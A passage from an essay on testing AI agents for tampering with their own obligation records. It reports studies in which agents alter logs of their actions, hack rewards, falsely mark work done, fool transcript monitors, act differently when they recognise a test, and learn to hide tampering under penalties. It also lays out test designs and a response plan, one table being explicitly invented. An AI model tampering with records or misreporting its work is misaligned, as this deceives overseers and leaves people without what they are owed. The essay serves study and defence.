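| Use a stricter prompt | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones | No significant difference on short problems |
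| Let the agent stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less | Agents did slightly worse |

A designer can hide the scoring script from an agent, but not an obligation record that the agent needs to do its work. Making the record read-only would stop the agent from deleting the coffee contract, but not from talking the office manager out of it. The last row of the table suggests giving the agent an honest alternative, such as telling the creditor that it can't meet an obligation. It is easy to test whether this reduces tampering.

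*LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten combinations of model and harness tested altered the logs of their own actions at least once when doing so raised their score. METR, which evaluates AI agents, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that at least 20% of the agents it examined after July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. METR considers this figure an underestimate. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, but no agent in these cases effectively erased the evidence from its transcripts or logs.

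The last finding offers limited reassurance, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence probably wouldn't appear in the list. METR also relies mostly on public reports and can't rule out worse cases that companies missed or didn't disclose. The three sources make it reasonable to expect that some current agents would alter an unprotected obligation record for a higher score. They don't show how often this would happen, because a log of past actions differs from a list of what the agent still has to do.

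Cheating also depends on the task. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks, where a false claim may leave little trace in the code, and in 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific piece of working code. In one open-ended task, every model that attempted it graded itself with an evaluation it had built. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, but a promise made in office work is more like the open-ended tasks, especially if the agent supplies the evidence that it kept the promise. A low rate of cheating in coding tests would therefore be weak evidence that the purchasing agent keeps an honest record.

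### How often agents simply forget

A test that counts unmet obligations will also count ones the agent simply forgot. The table shows how often each model in Wei and colleagues' study failed to keep a promise that nobody had tried to cancel.

| Model | No policy | With a policy on who may cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 25% |
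| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 67% |

A test has to subtract these rates as a baseline. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 61% of promises after someone without the right to cancel them told it to, but it dropped 64% without being told. The difference is −3 percentage points, so the 61% is not evidence of excessive obedience. The subtraction is fair because Wei and colleagues gave the episodes in each comparison the same length and announced the condition at the same step.

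The rates of forgetting range from 8% to 64%, so no single baseline suits every agent. Each figure also comes from only 36 runs, so the tester should measure forgetting again for the agent and tasks being tested. The tester should also check the tasks themselves. One of the six types of promise in the study was to post an announcement, but the request left out the text. Three models asked for the text instead of posting. The study counted this as dropping the promise, which could explain all of gpt-6.1-sol's 17%.

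The tester can learn more by finding out where each obligation was lost. The entry may still be in the store but missing from the text that the model received. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which software summarizes a conversation about cleaning up a mailbox, keeping the instruction to delete promotional emails and spam but dropping the user's constraint on how to do it. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from a model overlooking a constraint that is still somewhere in a long context. The tester can tell the two apart only if the harness saves the exact text that the model received at each step.

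If the entry was in that text, the agent may have forgotten the promise or failed to notice that it was time to act. *PM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on delayed tasks over a simulated week, separates what an agent remembers from when it acts. A tester could do something similar by copying the run just after the deadline and asking the copy what it still owes, which avoids reminding the agent in the real run.

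False "done" marks can also be honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it studied, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong branch. Similarly, a purchasing agent might email the centrifuge quotes to the wrong person and mark them as sent. Such mistakes should be about equally common whether or not a false mark benefits the agent, and a test can check this.

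### Episodes that differ only in the incentive

The test should run the same episode many times and change only a few things between runs. *DecepEval* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without an added inducement to deceive. In a long aviation-safety task, the inducement consisted of earlier commitments, a pending registry entry and an immediate reward. With these in place, the agent relied on an authorisation it knew was no longer valid and didn't mention the problem.

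For an obligation record, three conditions should vary:

- **Whether a change pays.** In half of the runs, Friday's script computes the score from the agent's file. In the other half, it uses a protected list and checks completion against outside evidence.
- **Whether the record is writable.** In half of the runs, the agent can read the old entries but not change them.
- **Whether the obligation is costly.** In half of the runs, the simulated coffee supplier offers a contract after one message. In the other half, it takes a dozen messages.

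*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that doing the work and reporting it may go together on easy tasks, but that difficult or tedious tasks take more effort to do while claiming to have done them still takes little. An agent that passes a test of one-message errands may therefore behave differently when it owes someone a long negotiation. The entry should have the same wording in both versions, so that neither is harder to summarise.

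The agent also has to know whether changing the record raises its score. The tester can state the scoring rule truthfully in the prompt, but the experiments in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* suggest that a sentence about grading may not affect behaviour. A better test would add runs in which the agent sees its score each Friday and continues for several weeks. If the designer plans to train the agent on its score, the most informative test is to train one copy under each scoring rule and compare the copies.

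The eight combinations might produce results like these invented ones. Each figure is the percentage of entries that the agent wrongly changed, or tried to change when the record was read-only.

| Condition | Easy obligation | Costly obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Writable, and a change pays | 9% | 31% |
| Writable, but a change doesn't pay | 8% | 10% |
| Read-only, but a change would pay | 2% | 22% |
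| Read-only, and a change wouldn't pay | 1% | 1% |

When the agent had an incentive to tamper, it wrongly changed 31% of the entries for demanding obligations, but it would probably have changed 10% anyway through carelessness. The incentive therefore accounts for 21 percentage points. For easy obligations it accounts for only one point, so a test without demanding obligations would have missed nearly all of the tampering. In the read-only runs, the agent often tried to change entries for demanding obligations, but the file permissions stopped it. A designer who saw only the final files from those runs might have concluded that the agent was honest.

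In the read-only runs, the tester should also look for substitutes for tampering, such as messages pressing creditors to release the agent. If these become more common, the incentive is still affecting the agent's behaviour.

### Comparing the record with the creditors' copies

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, treat tampering with the evaluator as an outcome to measure in its own right. A test of obligation records can do the same by comparing the agent's file with the copies that creditors hold:

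1. If a creditor has an entry that the file lacks, something has deleted it.
2. If the entry exists but the harness didn't load it, something has hidden it.
3. If the terms differ and the creditor didn't agree to the change, something has edited it.
4. If the file shows a discharge without outside evidence, a release that the creditor didn't give, or a promise that no creditor recognises, the entry is false.

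The comparison shows what changed but not which program changed it, so the tester also needs a log of the programs that wrote to the file. The harness shouldn't be the only source of this log, because Dai and colleagues found that a second, independent log exposes false entries that a harness's own hash chain misses.

The comparison should run where the agent can't see it. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which a program outside the agent's session checks whether a task is complete. The program can read the service's state but not change it, and its results never enter the agent's context. If the purchasing agent could see the results, it could learn which entries the tester was checking.

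Asking a model to read the transcripts is a useful addition to other checks but a poor replacement for them. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on larger ones. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility", even though its code contradicted the task. An agent that deletes the coffee contract could just as plausibly say it was clearing out old entries.

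A tester could also give the agent an obligation that it can't meet. Suppose the lab manager asks for quotes from three suppliers for a part that only one company sells. The agent can tell her so and leave the entry open until she changes the terms. If it marks three quotes as sent, the tester knows the entry is false without having to judge the quality of the work. Impossible obligations can't show how the agent treats obligations that it could meet with effort, so they should supplement tests of those.

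### How many obligations to plant

To find out whether entries disappear, the tester can arrange for colleagues to request specific things, keep their own copies, and check later whether the record still lists them. If the agent removes each planted entry with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one removal among n entries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a removal rate of 5%, 60 planted obligations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one removal. If all 60 survive, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. Lower rates take much larger tests:

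| Removal rate | Obligations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a removal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

The last row shows the rate at which GPT-4o edited the checklist in single attempts. A test with 60 obligations would have about an 11% chance of detecting an agent that tampered this rarely. Whether a rate below 5% is good enough depends on what the agent owes. An office might accept it for delivery dates but not for payments.

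These numbers assume that the removals are independent, which they won't be if the tester plants several obligations in the same episode. An agent that wipes its file removes all of them at once. For m obligations per episode with a correlation of ρ between them, 60 obligations are worth only about

60 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five per episode and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20, and finding no removals would show only that the rate is below about 14%. Planting one obligation in each of 60 episodes avoids the problem. Wei and colleagues allow for a similar dependence by grouping their results by type of promise when they compute confidence intervals.

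Sixty obligations are also enough only if entries almost never disappear by accident. Otherwise, the tester has to compare the rate of missing entries with a baseline rate of accidental losses, which takes more data. The table shows roughly how many independent obligations each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two rates at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate when a change doesn't pay | Rate when a change pays | Obligations per condition |
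|---|---|---|
| 8% | 28% | 57 |
| 8% | 13% | 590 |
| 64% | 69% | 1,400 |

A test that counts unmet promises would need hundreds of runs to detect a small effect, because it starts from a baseline like those in Wei and colleagues' study. A test that counts changes to the file can use far fewer runs if the harness never loses entries by itself, so it makes sense to repair the harness before testing the agent.

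Each run should also last long enough for tampering to begin. Huang and colleagues identified the first sign of cheating in 51 runs, and in half of those it appeared after about 71% of the run. A trial that stopped the purchasing agent on Wednesday could miss any tampering with the file just before Friday's score.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave well because it has recognised a planted obligation. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the planted obligations and never tampers with those, but removes others at a rate q. The tester then observes a removal rate of only (1 − r)q. If all 60 planted obligations survive and the agent recognised none of them, q is probably below 5%. That limit rises to about 10% if the agent recognised half of them, and to about 49% if it recognised 90%, in which case the tester learns very little about q.

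Recognizing a test could also make an agent look worse. A model that thinks the simulated office is a game may change entries that it would leave alone if it thought a real person was waiting. If an agent tampers often in an artificial test, the designer should therefore run a more realistic one, and shouldn't give the agent write access to a real record in the meantime.

The best way to make a test hard to recognise is to plant obligations in ordinary work. During a normal week, the office manager could ask for something she might want, using her usual channel and wording. A simulated supplier would stand out, so the request should involve real but inexpensive tasks. The tester can then give another copy of the model a mixture of planted and ordinary requests and ask it to pick out the planted ones. If it does no better than chance, the agent probably can't recognise them either, at least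 from the wording.

The tester can also check the real obligations against creditors' copies. If real entries disappear more often than planted ones, the agent may be recognising the planted ones. The two groups may differ in how much work they require, so the tester should compare entries that require similar amounts. This check still works after the formal test has ended.

An obligation planted as a test uses the agent's time and can confuse colleagues who don't know about it. Someone outside the agent's control should keep a sealed list of the planted obligations, so that people can later tell them apart from real ones.

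### What to do after a finding

Suppose a comparison in week five shows that the purchasing agent deleted the coffee contract on Tuesday of week four. Restoring the record would overwrite evidence, so the operator should first remove the agent's write access and save the damaged file, the logs and the text the model received.

The operator can then restore the missing entry from the office manager's copy or another copy outside the agent's reach. Outside copies can't confirm that entries written after the deletion are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly say they can't guarantee the truth of what a log records once an intruder has taken over. If the agent wrote "chair returned" on Wednesday of week four, someone has to check with the designer or the supplier.

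The office manager should hear about the deletion straight away, even if the investigation is unfinished. The agent still owes her a contract, and she may be paying a worse price for coffee or assuming that somebody is negotiating. The message should cover what the agent promised, what happened to the entry and who will now do the work. She can then decide whether she still wants the contract. Other creditors in the same file should each get a list of their recorded entries so that they can report anything missing.

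The operator should discard the score for week four and for any later week that started from the damaged file, because training on those scores would reinforce the deletion. If training has already used them, the safest course is to return to a version of the model from before the deletion and train again without them. The operator should also leave those scores out when choosing between versions of the agent.

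Keeping the episode and giving it a large penalty discourages the deletion, but the penalty applies only to tampering that someone discovers. An agent trained this way may learn to tamper less visibly, as the REALab agent did. Discarding the reward avoids this pressure to hide tampering, but it does not remove a habit that the agent already has. A designer who does use penalties can keep a separate set of planted obligations that never affects training, and use it to check whether the tampering has stopped or just become harder to see.

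The operator should also look for earlier cases. One removal among 60 planted obligations is consistent with a true rate from 0.04% to 8.9%. If the agent has handled 2,000 obligations, it may have removed only one or as many as about 180. The operator should search back to the first episode that this version of the agent worked on, and include other offices that use it. It should compare every creditor's copy with the record rather than search only for similar deletions, because the agent may also have edited deadlines or forged discharges.

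The operator needs to find out why the deletion happened before letting the agent write to the record again. The harness can restart the agent from Monday of week four many times, half of them with a score that the file can't affect. If the entry disappears equally often in both halves, the likely cause is carelessness or a software fault, and a larger penalty won't help. If it disappears mainly in the runs where deleting it improves the score, the operator should change the scoring rule or the agent's access, then repeat the test with obligations that the agent hasn't seen.
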